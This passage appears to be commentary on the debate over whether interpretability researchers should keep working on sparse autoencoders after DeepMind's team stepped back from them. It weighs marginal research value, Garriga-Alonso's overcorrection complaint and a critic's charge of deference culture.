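The team's argument is about what one more researcher should do, which depends on what everyone else is doing, so it doesn't show that everyone should have made the same choice. The field loses little when one team stops working on SAEs while many others continue. But if most of them leave, there may be nobody left to fix faults such as absorption, and the next person to work on those faults becomes more valuable. The team finds it hard to tell whether ambitious research is overcrowded.

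Garriga-Alonso, writing as agarriga, had already reported that people were telling him SAEs don't work and implying that he should study something else. His complaint that this is an overcorrection is fair, because DeepMind's team never went that far. But he also thinks that finding the concepts a model uses is the only way to fully understand how it thinks. That claim is too strong, because Gao's sparse models and decomposing a model's weights are other possible routes.

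In reply to DeepMind's essay, a long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability argued that the disappointment with SAEs had been entirely foreseeable and blamed a culture of deferring to a few admired researchers. If that culture drew too many people to SAEs in 2024, it could also have led too many of them to leave when a prominent team changed its mind.
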